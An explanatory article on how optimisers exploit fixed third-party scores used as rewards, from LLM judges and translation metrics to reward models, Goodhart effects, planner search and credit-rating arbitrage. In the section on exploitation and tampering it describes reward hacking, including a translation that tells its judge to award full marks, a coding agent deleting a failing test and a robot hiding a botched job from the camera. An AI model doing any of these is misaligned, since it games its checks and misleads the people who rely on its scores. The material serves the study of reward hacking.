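# How optimisers exploit fixed third-party scores used as rewards

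## What a fixed third-party score is and how it becomes a reward

A fixed third-party score is a rating from a source other than the people who train or steer a system, made by a method that does not change in response to what the system does. The rater may be a person, an agency, a metric or another AI model. Developers use such scores as rewards because the quality they want, such as faithful translation or lower pollution from a company, is slow and expensive to measure directly. The score serves as a proxy for that quality. An optimiser that raises the score may also improve the quality. It exploits the score when it uses the rater's errors to raise it without improving the quality.

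The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, in which Tencent trained its translation model Hunyuan-MT-7B by reinforcement learning on a reward with four parts. Two of them grade overall quality: XCOMET-XXL, a translation metric from the company Unbabel and its university partners, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general-purpose language model prompted to mark translations. Tencent built neither, and their weights stay fixed while the translation model trains. Tencent's team added two terms of its own. One rewards overlap between the key terms in the output and those in a reference translation. The other penalises repetition, because models tended to repeat themselves late in training, so much that the run could collapse.

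Tencent also used DeepSeek's model to write part of the translator's first fine-tuning data and to grade the data for filtering. Any qualities the model overrates in translations may therefore have entered the training data before they affected the reward.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The judge may be told to give only one overall mark, or it may be given a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Tencent moved from an overall mark to a rubric. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor model whose judge grades accuracy, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately, and the system then combines the grades into one reward.

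### Tables, scorers and models fitted to tables

The simplest fixed score is a static table, which lists existing items with a rating beside each. Credit ratings are the oldest familiar example. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Updated Investor Bulletin* describes a credit rating as an assessment of a borrower's ability to pay its debts, typically on a letter scale from AAA down to D for default. The current text of the European Union's regulation on rating agencies (2024) defines a rating as an opinion, which is accurate because nobody can look up the true probability that a given bond will default.

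ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, but what they measure is loosely defined. A separate EU regulation on ESG rating providers lets the term cover a company's characteristics, its exposure to risks or its impact on the world. These can differ. For example, a coastal factory may do little harm to the climate and still be highly exposed to climate risks. *Defined ranking system* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, adds that an ESG rating expresses the provider's value judgement, sorted into ranked categories.

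To turn such a table into a reward takes one line of arithmetic. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing*, trained a trading system on the thirty companies of the Dow Jones index with the reward

$$\text{Reward} = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t} + \alpha \sum_i w_i\, \text{ESG}_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the portfolio in company $i$, $r_{i,t}$ is that company's return at time $t$, $\text{ESG}_i$ is its rating from one of four agencies, and $\alpha$ sets how much the ratings count (they used 1, after putting both terms on a common scale). Garrido-Merchán, Mora-Figueroa Cruz-Guzmán and Coronado Vaca (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for ESG financial portfolio management*, used a grant and a tax instead: the reward rises when the portfolio's ESG score beats that of an equally weighted index and falls when it lags, in proportion to the gap.

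In both set-ups the policy, meaning the trained system's rule for choosing actions, can only move money among companies that already have ratings, but this can still do harm. The ESG term in the equation is linear in the portfolio weights, so on its own it is largest when all the money is in the top-rated company. If the agency overrated that company, the portfolio's ESG score is too high by the full amount of the error.

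Rated companies cannot edit the table, but they can change what the rater sees before the next edition by choosing what to disclose and how to present it. At the largest credit agencies, issuers pay for their own ratings, and the SEC warns that an agency paid this way may lean towards higher ratings to keep the client.

A frozen scorer gives the optimiser far more room, because it grades items that did not exist when its makers finished it. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scorer, XCOMET-XXL, which predicts an overall grade for a translation and marks the stretches of text that it classes as errors. A minor error takes 1 point off a maximum of 25, a major error 5 and a critical error 10. When a reference translation is available, the grade inferred from those errors makes up two ninths of the final score, and direct predictions of quality make up the rest.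 Missing one critical error therefore raises the inferred grade by 0.4 and the final score by about 0.09, even if the direct predictions do not change. A policy trained against this metric can write any sentence, including sentences whose errors the metric tends to miss.

(Some ESG products sit between a table and a scorer. The European Union separates ESG opinions, which involve an analyst, from ESG scores, which come from a pre-set statistical or algorithmic system alone. Inside the agency, such a system can grade a new company on demand. An investor who buys only the results still holds a table.)

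Sometimes the third party hands over ratings and no function, and the trainer has to fit one. The result is a reward model, a model trained on ratings or comparisons to predict a score for new items. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the data with PRISM, a public collection of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. In one entry the question is who the South African president is. The losing answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, given prompt $x$, at

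$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Training adjusts the score function $r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. In the pair about the president, the winner is correct, longer and more hedged, and the pair does not show why it won. Other pairs may settle which of these features people cared about. If they don't, the reward model will also give higher scores for length and hedging.

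The trainer can refit this model or fit several of them, but refitting can't supply the opinions of PRISM's participants on an answer that the policy wrote afterwards. A policy optimised against the reward model can produce new items just as freely as one optimised against someone else's frozen scorer, and the score now includes the model's mistakes in predicting the raters as well as the raters' own mistakes. XCOMET's scores contain both kinds of error. Its makers trained it only on existing public annotations, so it is a model fitted to a static table for them and a frozen scorer for Tencent.

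### What "fixed" rules out

A third-party score is fixed if it does not change in response to the optimiser's behaviour. It may still change for other reasons. A credit agency, for example, may change a rating at any time and without warning. A trainer using a fixed score therefore lacks two things that a trainer with raters on call would have.

The more obvious loss is fresh human labels for the new outputs a policy produces as training changes it. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on the outputs people originally rated doesn't guarantee accuracy on these new ones, some of which may have been absent from the ratings. A trainer with annotators would send them a batch of the new outputs. XCOMET's annotations come mostly from the yearly WMT translation evaluations between 2017 and 2022. They include about a million simple quality grades over 36 language pairs, and 176,000 examples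 with detailed error marking over 14. Hunyuan-MT's 33 languages make 1,056 translation directions. For most of those directions, XCOMET's grade extrapolates from human judgements of other language pairs and of older systems' output.

Unlike a human rater, a frozen scorer also can't learn from being fooled. A human editor who catches a translator padding sentences will read the next page more warily, but a frozen scorer gives the same trick the same marks every time. Its developers can only guess at tricks beforehand. Adding artificial failures to the training data helps with the ones they think of. XCOMET's developers added failures such as a random sentence in place of the translation, or a short phrase repeated up to ten times.

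Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes fixed-evaluator adaptation, where only the policy changes, from evaluator–policy co-adaptation, where people also revise the scorer in response. Revising the scorer gives the trainer an option that isn't available with a fixed score, but it doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. A scorer can also stay fixed throughout a training run but change from one model to the next, as it did when Tencent switched to a rubric.

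### Score, target quality and error

It helps to write the score as a sum. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first put all raters on a common scale and then split the score that rater $j$ gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$. With their error term written out in its two parts, this is

$$s_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the target quality. The offset $b_j$ captures how generous rater $j$ is on this prompt as a whole. The shared error $c$ is the part of the mistake that all the raters make together, and the rater-specific error $u_j$ is the part that differs from rater to rater. (Sign conventions vary. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as true value minus score, so an overrated output has a negative gap.)

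The offset is harmless because it adds the same amount to every candidate for a prompt, so it cannot change which one scores highest. Errors that depend on the output can, as in this made-up example. Translation A has a quality of 0.80 and translation B 0.70. Two raters both overrate smooth phrasing, which gives A a shared error of −0.05 and B one of +0.10. The first rater's quirks add 0.08 to A and subtract 0.02 from B, while the second rater's subtract 0.08 from A and add 0.02 to B. The first rater therefore scores A at 0.83 and B at 0.78, and picks the better translation by luck. The second scores them at 0.67 and 0.82. Averaging the two raters' scores cancels the quirks and leaves A at 0.75 and B at 0.80, so the worse translation wins because of their shared error.

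The user's purpose defines $q$, so the same rating can be accurate for one user and wrong for another. An ESG rating that tracks a company's exposure to climate risk has a small error for an insurer but may have a large one for an investor who wants lower emissions.

### From a score to an optimised system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the standard recipe for language models, which is to teach the model to follow instructions, train a reward model, and then optimise against it. Best-of-n is a simple way to do the last step. The system draws n candidate outputs for the same prompt, the scorer grades each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, so best-of-n can find an exploit only if the original model already produces it occasionally. Suppose one output in a thousand has a flaw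 that makes the scorer overrate it. Ten draws will include such an output about 1% of the time, and a thousand draws about 63%.

Reinforcement learning from a score makes a lasting change to the policy. The policy writes an output for a prompt, the scorer returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats with the updated policy. Over many rounds, an output that the starting model would almost never have written can become routine, so training can find rare scorer errors that best-of-n would need an enormous n to find. Wahi adds a third route, automatic rewriting of the system's standing prompt. The weights don't change, but a phrase that raises the score can stay in the instructions and affect every later answer.

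Tencent used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how much training raises or lowers that output's probability. Scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The subtraction removes the offset $b_j$. But because of the division, scores of 0.799, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.801 also become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so when the outputs are equally good, small scorer errors become a full-strength training signal. GRPO became known for its use in mathematics, where a program can often check whether the answer is right, but Tencent applied it to graders whose scores are only estimates.

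Trainers commonly add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its starting probability. The training objective is the expected score minus $\tau$ times this divergence, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to one.

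If $s$ is written as quality plus error, the multiplier is the product of $e^{q/\tau}$ and $e^{\text{error}/\tau}$. The penalty damps both factors in the same way because it doesn't distinguish deserved points from undeserved ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, overrating an output by 0.1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable as an equally good and equally common output that the scorer grades correctly. With $\tau = 0.02$, it becomes about 148 times as probable. Best-of-n also has a built-in limit on how far it can move from the original model. Wahi cites a proof that the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

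### Exploiting a score and tampering with it

Writers on AI safety often use "reward hacking" to mean both exploitation, where the policy produces an output that the scorer overrates, and tampering, where the policy interferes with the machinery that produces, carries or stores the score. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy places blind spots and the manipulation of judges at the evaluator level, and rewritten tests, doctored logs and altered observation channels at the environment level.

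Running an untouched copy of the scorer on the same output is a practical way to tell exploitation from tampering. The copy will reproduce an exploited score, because the fault lies in the scorer's judgement, but not a tampered one. A translation that ends with a line telling the judge to award full marks is therefore exploitation, however crude, since a clean copy of the judge may also give it full marks. A coding agent that deletes a failing test has tampered with the scorer. Camera tricks are harder to classify. If a robot blocks the camera's view of a botched job, a clean scorer gives the same high score when it receives the same footage, but a low one if somebody moves the camera so that the job is visible.

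Tampering with a score requires access to the system that holds it. A translation model that can only return text cannot reach the files where Tencent keeps its scores, and a portfolio policy cannot log in to a rating agency. Both can still exploit a score by producing text, or choosing companies, that the rater misjudges.

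## Why picking the highest score also picks the rater's errors

On average, the scorer overrates the output that best-of-n picks, even though best-of-n doesn't tailor its outputs to the scorer. This happens even if the scorer's errors average zero over all the candidates. A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer made a mistake in its favour, and both usually contribute to the winner's score.

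### The best of a hundred

Suppose each candidate's quality and the scorer's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about $\sqrt{2} \times 2.51 \approx 3.55$. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so each supplies half of that on average. The winner's quality therefore averages about 1.77, and the scorer overrates it by the same amount on average. Selecting by true quality would give a winner with an average quality of about 2.51.

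If quality and error have standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the winner's average quality and average overstatement are

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,\kappa_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,\kappa_n$$

Both grow slowly with $n$. For large $n$, $\kappa_n$ is close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so doubling the overstatement requires increasing the number of candidates from $n$ to about $n^4$. The approximation is poor for small batches. With four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03. The table uses exact values for the example with equal spreads.

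| Candidates | Score of the pick | Quality of the pick (and its overstatement) | Quality of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The pick's quality is 71% of the best available in every row. That fraction is the correlation between score and quality, which doesn't depend on $n$. So in this example a bigger batch always gives a better output, even though the score overstates its quality by more and more.

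Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. Shrinking the estimates corrects the exaggeration. In the example with equal spreads, this means halving every score, which corrects the expected value but keeps the ranking, and so the pick, the same. Shrinking would change the pick only if the scorer were noisier on some candidates than on others, because noisier scores need more shrinking.

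Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in small Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, the loop tests them on a fixed set of questions, and the top version replaces the current one if it scores better. Another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, give a close estimate of true accuracy. With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate set of runs with 16 selection questions, only 1 to 51% of the winner's apparent lead over the average rewrite was real.

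A loop like this can also make the instruction worse, because it replaces the current instruction whenever a rewrite scores higher. If every rewrite is slightly worse than the current instruction, noise will sometimes give one a higher score, and the loop will record the decline as a gain. This could happen in practice, since after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were competing with. Hu and Tang saw such declines in exploratory runs, but did not see them again in the pre-registered ones. One possible reason is that an instruction accepted partly by luck keeps its lucky score on the reused questions, and later rewrites have to beat that score.

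### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption, because under it very large errors almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens without this assumption. The paper models selection as keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold $t$, then lets $t$ rise without limit. It still assumes that quality and error are independent.

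Some errors are light-tailed, in the sense that the chance of an error above $t+1$, divided by the chance of one above $t$, shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Normal errors are one example. With such errors, the average quality of the selected outputs rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that quality has a finite mean and no ceiling.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. The average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs if the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition that lognormal and power-law distributions satisfy, and the tail of quality is thinner than the tail of error by somewhat more than a factor of $t$. With normal errors, each further point of error is much rarer than the one before, so a very high score most likely comes from a combination of high quality and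 large error. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from a single enormous error, and such errors occur mostly on ordinary outputs.

The selected outputs are no worse on average than random ones, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this failure. A follow-up proof, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, shows that the result holds whenever error is independent of quality. For any given error, a score threshold removes only outputs below some quality level, which can't lower the average quality.

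These theorems describe what happens as the batch grows without limit, but people use finite batches. Suppose quality is standard normal, as before, and the scorer is perfect except that it adds 20 points for the flaw that one output in a thousand has. The highest-scoring of 10 outputs then averages 1.52 in quality, and the highest-scoring of 100 averages 2.27. With 1,000 outputs the average falls to 1.37, because the batch usually contains a flawed output, which gets the top score whatever its quality. With 10,000 there are about ten flawed outputs, the best of them gets the top score, and the average rises to 1.50. It doesn't return to 2.27 until the batch exceeds 50,000. The favourable theorem holds here, because the error is bounded and independent of quality, but it doesn't help someone who draws a thousand samples.

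Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case. Heavy tails therefore don't easily explain the fall in quality that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found as optimisation against reward models continued. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute the fall to error that depends on quality.

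Dependence can do a lot of damage even if the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal and the scorer is exact, except on outputs of quality between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. High scores then come almost entirely from that middle band, and quality stops rising. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs near the top of the band need the least luck.)

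Selection can also do harm. In one made-up case, half of all outputs are good, with quality 1 and a score of exactly 1. The other half are bad, with quality 0 and a score of +5 or −5 with equal odds. The average quality of a random output is 0.5, but the average quality of the highest-scoring output in a batch of ten is about 0.06, because nearly every batch contains a bad output that scored +5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

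### Four Goodhart effects

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four types, which often occur together.

The best-of-100 example is a case of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Although this affects every imperfect measure, *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart problem to deal with, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it.

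Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design speed but read too low above it, so anyone who relies on it in stronger winds will underestimate the damage. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can occur suddenly. XCOMET's grades for unfamiliar language pairs carry this risk.

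A model can be accurate on past data and still recommend a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes from the level of a treatment between 0 and 1. The model's average error on randomly assigned historical data can be as small as one likes. But because the line slopes upwards, the model recommends the maximum level, where the real outcome is zero.

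In best-of-n, a larger $n$ makes the model's rare outputs more likely to appear among the candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick among its answers. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to answers that are unlike the reward model's training data and score highly because of superficial features.

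Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length alone yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a teacher who drills pupils in exam technique can raise their marks without improving their knowledge of the subject.

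Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, such as a company that chooses what to disclose before a rating agency's next review. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* excluded this type because its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and it warned that its curves might no longer hold once models could.

### Hackable proxies

None of this says which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put a strict version of the question. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, such as the true one and the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

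$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A higher proxy score then means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain.

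The previously safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten, which earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Picking the policy with the higher proxy score therefore means picking the one with the lower true reward.

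Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant across policies or both rank all policies in the same order. The argument is short if a policy may choose at random, at the start, which of two other policies to follow. As a mixture of the worst and best policies shifts from all-worst to all-best, both returns rise steadily. Any other policy ties with the mixture at some proportion $\alpha$ on the first reward and at some proportion $\beta$ on the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. If they are equal for every policy, the two rankings are identical. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but with a finite list of policies, a non-trivial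 unhackable proxy always exists.

So any fixed score that ranks policies even slightly differently from its user is hackable, and that includes every score in practical use. But in the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The theorem covers only whether a bad pair of policies exists, not how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one or how large the loss would be. In the best-of-100 example, the scorer misranks many pairs, yet quality still rises with every increase in $n$. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could earn an enormous true reward by solving climate change but never will.

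### A planner that searches against its scorer

We therefore need experiments to find out how often ordinary search goes wrong. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports an unusually clean one on simulated robots. The robot starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step the planner makes 256 noisy variants of that policy's next 20 actions, simulates them, and adds up a learned scorer's rewards for each. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the variants, with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$. The search is gentle at $\lambda = 3$ and hard at $\lambda = 0.01$, where nearly all the weight goes to the top-scored plans, much as in best-of-n. In the main experiments the planner uses the true simulator, so it predicts the results of its actions correctly and can only be misled about how good those results are.

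The scorers are small neural networks fitted to comparisons between pairs of clips. For two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, crowd workers supplied 2,000 comparisons and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively. For a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, an artificial teacher supplied up to 2,000 comparisons and was right on 86 to 88% of them. The two authors also compared several hundred drawer and plate pairs without seeing the true returns. They were right about 97% of the time, excluding pairs they called too close to tell.

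The table gives the true return, meaning the reward the simulator itself assigns, averaged over 10 or 20 runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
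| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered the true return in every row. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. With synthetic labels, the arm stopped in a corner of the workspace that did not appear in the training data.

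The last column shows that the scorer usually causes the poor results, since the same search with the true reward beat the cloned policy. Hopper is an exception, where even a perfect scorer lost under harder search (575 to 396) because the robot fell over too far ahead for a 20-step plan to cover. On the window task, search with a learned scorer raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. More labels helped on some tasks but not others. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task (948), but its return fell to 319 on the plate task. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones. On the plate task, 300 human labels gave a return of 1,066 under hard search, against 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs.

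Whether a little search helps depends on how well the scores correlate with true returns on the planner's variants, just as it depended on the correlation between score and quality in the best-of-100 example. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, reveals little about this correlation because the held-out pairs come from the old data. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores for the planner's own 256 variants had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The Hopper scorer's correlation was only 0.08 at single steps on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's variants.

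The human-label scorer had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but was the worst one to plan against. Bakshi and Bose attributed part of this to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeller could not tell apart. When they ranked the plans in all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, still ranked by true return, hard search never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among plans that differ slightly, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hardest.

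Bakshi and Bose also prove a worst-case bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. If the errors over $n$ candidates have standard deviation $\sigma$, picking the top-scored candidate can overstate the gain by as much as $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 10$\sigma$ for 100 candidates. Independent normal errors gave 1.77$\sigma$. The worst case requires all the error to fall on the top-scored candidate, but a planner that makes a new choice at every step has many chances to come near it.

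In a simpler test, a scorer picked the best of $N$ noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With 500 synthetic labels, its picks did clearly worse than a single noisy copy once $N$ reached 16, on both the drawer and the plate. With 2,000 labels, its picks did better than a single copy at every $N$. A scorer that used camera images had 87% held-out accuracy, but the arm opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 hard-search runs with it. All the experiments used small networks in simulation, and only two people supplied the arm's human labels, so the losses may differ in size on other systems.

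Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Spending half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's episodes raised the hard-search return from 504 to 834, but a trainer with a fixed score can't do this. The safest remedy that left the scorer unchanged was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own variants, use the rankings to estimate how far to trust the scorer, and limit the search accordingly. This kept 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return on the plate and the drawer, but the rankings came from the simulator's true returns, which wouldn't be available on a real robot. When one author ranked the 100 pairs for a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author ranked them.

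## How investors and companies exploit credit and ESG ratings

Unlike the planner, which had no information about its scorer's mistakes, people in finance often know that ratings contain mistakes and look for them. An investor can search among investments with the same rating for one that is overrated, and a rated company can search for the cheapest change that raises its rating. The best evidence on investors comes from credit ratings, and the best on companies from ESG ratings.

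### Choosing among securities with the same rating

An asset-backed security pays its owners out of a pool of loans, such as mortgages. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools a hundred or so of these securities and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if most of the securities in the pool have lower ratings. In the CDOs that Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) studied in *Lemons and CDOs*, S&P gave an AAA rating to about 30% of the underlying securities by face value, but to over 80% of the CDOs' own obligations.

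When an agency rated a CDO, it judged each security in the pool by its existing rating alone. Suppose two mortgage securities are both rated AA, but one sells at full face value and the other at 95% of it because traders think it riskier. With $95 million, the CDO's sponsor can buy $95 million in face value of the first or $100 million of the second. The agency treats every dollar of AA face value alike, so the sponsor has a reason to buy the riskier security, a practice known as ratings arbitrage.

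If a rating is quality plus error, two securities with the same rating can differ in quality only if their errors differ by the same amount. Some of the error is rounding, since a letter grade covers a range of risks. So if market prices rank the securities correctly, the cheapest one in a rating class is the most overrated. CDO sponsors could therefore use prices to find the agency's errors.

Arbitrage also requires buyers. Regulators let financial institutions hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a bank could buy one backed by a risky pool, collect the higher yield, and still meet its capital requirements.

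### What happened to the securities inside CDOs

The contents of CDOs are normally private. But in January 2008 the investment firm Pershing Square, which was reportedly betting against two bond insurers, posted online the contents of 528 CDOs that those insurers had covered. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer matched these contents to a database of 86,294 asset-backed securities issued since 2002. A quarter of the securities in the database were in at least one of the CDOs. They then counted how many notches (single steps, such as AAA to AA+) S&P took off each security's rating between July 2007 and July 2009.

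The table gives the average number of notches lost. A cash CDO owns the securities in its pool, while a synthetic CDO holds contracts whose payments depend on securities it doesn't own.

| Rating in mid-2007 | In none of the CDOs | In cash CDOs only | In synthetic CDOs only | In both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| AA | 4.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| A | 4.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
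| BBB | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| BB and below | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

At every initial rating, securities in CDOs fell further than securities outside them. In a regression that controls for initial rating, the extra fall was 3.0 notches for securities in cash CDOs, 4.1 for those in synthetic CDOs and 4.6 for those in both. Securities outside the CDOs fell 3.0 notches on average, so Faltin-Traeger and Mayer describe the downgrades of securities in CDOs as at least twice as severe.

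That average somewhat overstates the gap, because AAA securities fell least and made up 71% of the securities outside the CDOs but only 20% of those in cash CDOs. Securities in CDOs fell between 1.2 and 2.3 times as far as outside securities with the same rating. The ratio is about 2 for the AA and A securities that made up most of the cash CDOs. It is lower for BBB securities, partly because the count stops at CCC−, ten notches below BBB, which left them less far to fall.

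Pershing Square's list covers about three quarters of the comparable CDOs that S&P rated, so some of the "outside" securities were presumably in CDOs missing from the list. This probably also makes the gap look smaller than it is.

About half of the gap comes from public information, such as the type of loan, the half-year of issue, the sponsor's credit rating and the yield at issue. With all of these controls, the extra fall is 1.5 notches for cash CDOs, 1.7 for synthetic ones and 2.7 for both. That is 50 to 90% of the 3.0-notch average, which matches the range in the paper's introduction but not the 50 to 100% in its abstract.

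Price may explain some of the remaining gap. The regression includes each security's yield at issue but not its price when a CDO bought it, because few of those trades left a public record. Sponsors who bought the cheapest securities in each rating class would have produced a similar gap, even without private knowledge of the loans.

Old ratings should be easier to exploit than fresh ones, since investors have had longer to learn what the rater missed. The evidence is mixed. Among securities issued in the first half of 2007, the extra fall in rating with full controls was 1.0 notch for those in cash CDOs and 1.3 for those in both cash and synthetic CDOs, well below the figures for the whole sample. For those in synthetic CDOs, it was 1.7 notches, the same as in the whole sample.

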